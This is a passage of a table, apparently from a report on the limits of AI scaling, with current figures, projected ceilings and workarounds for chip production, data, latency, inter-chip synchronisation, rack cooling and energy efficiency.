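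| Chip production | Size of a run; total number of copies | Computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by 2030 | More packaging and memory factories |
| Data | Size of a run on existing data | 17 trillion tokens for Trinity Large | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | AI-written text, reinforcement learning |
| Data movement | Size of an efficient run | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the largest known run of 2025 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 3 × 10³⁰ with larger batches | Larger batches, faster links |
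| Latency wall | Size of any run with a deadline | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the largest known run of 2025 | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP | Larger batches, fewer layers, lower latency |
| Synchronisation between chips | Speed of one chain of thought | About 830 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B on eight GPUs | About 1,760 tokens per second for Llama 405B on 128 chips | Faster exchanges, good drafters |
| Distance between sites | Speed of a chain split between them | Operators usually keep each chain at one site | About 20 tokens per second over 5,000 km, split by layers | Good drafters, models that fit at one site |
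| Heat and wiring in a rack | Number of chips in one fast group | 72 GPUs and about 120 kilowatts in Nvidia's 2025 rack | As many chips as builders can cool within a metre or two of copper cable | Better cooling, cheap optical links |
| Energy per operation | Computing from a given power supply | 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule on an H100 | About 200 times the H100's efficiency | Reversible circuits |
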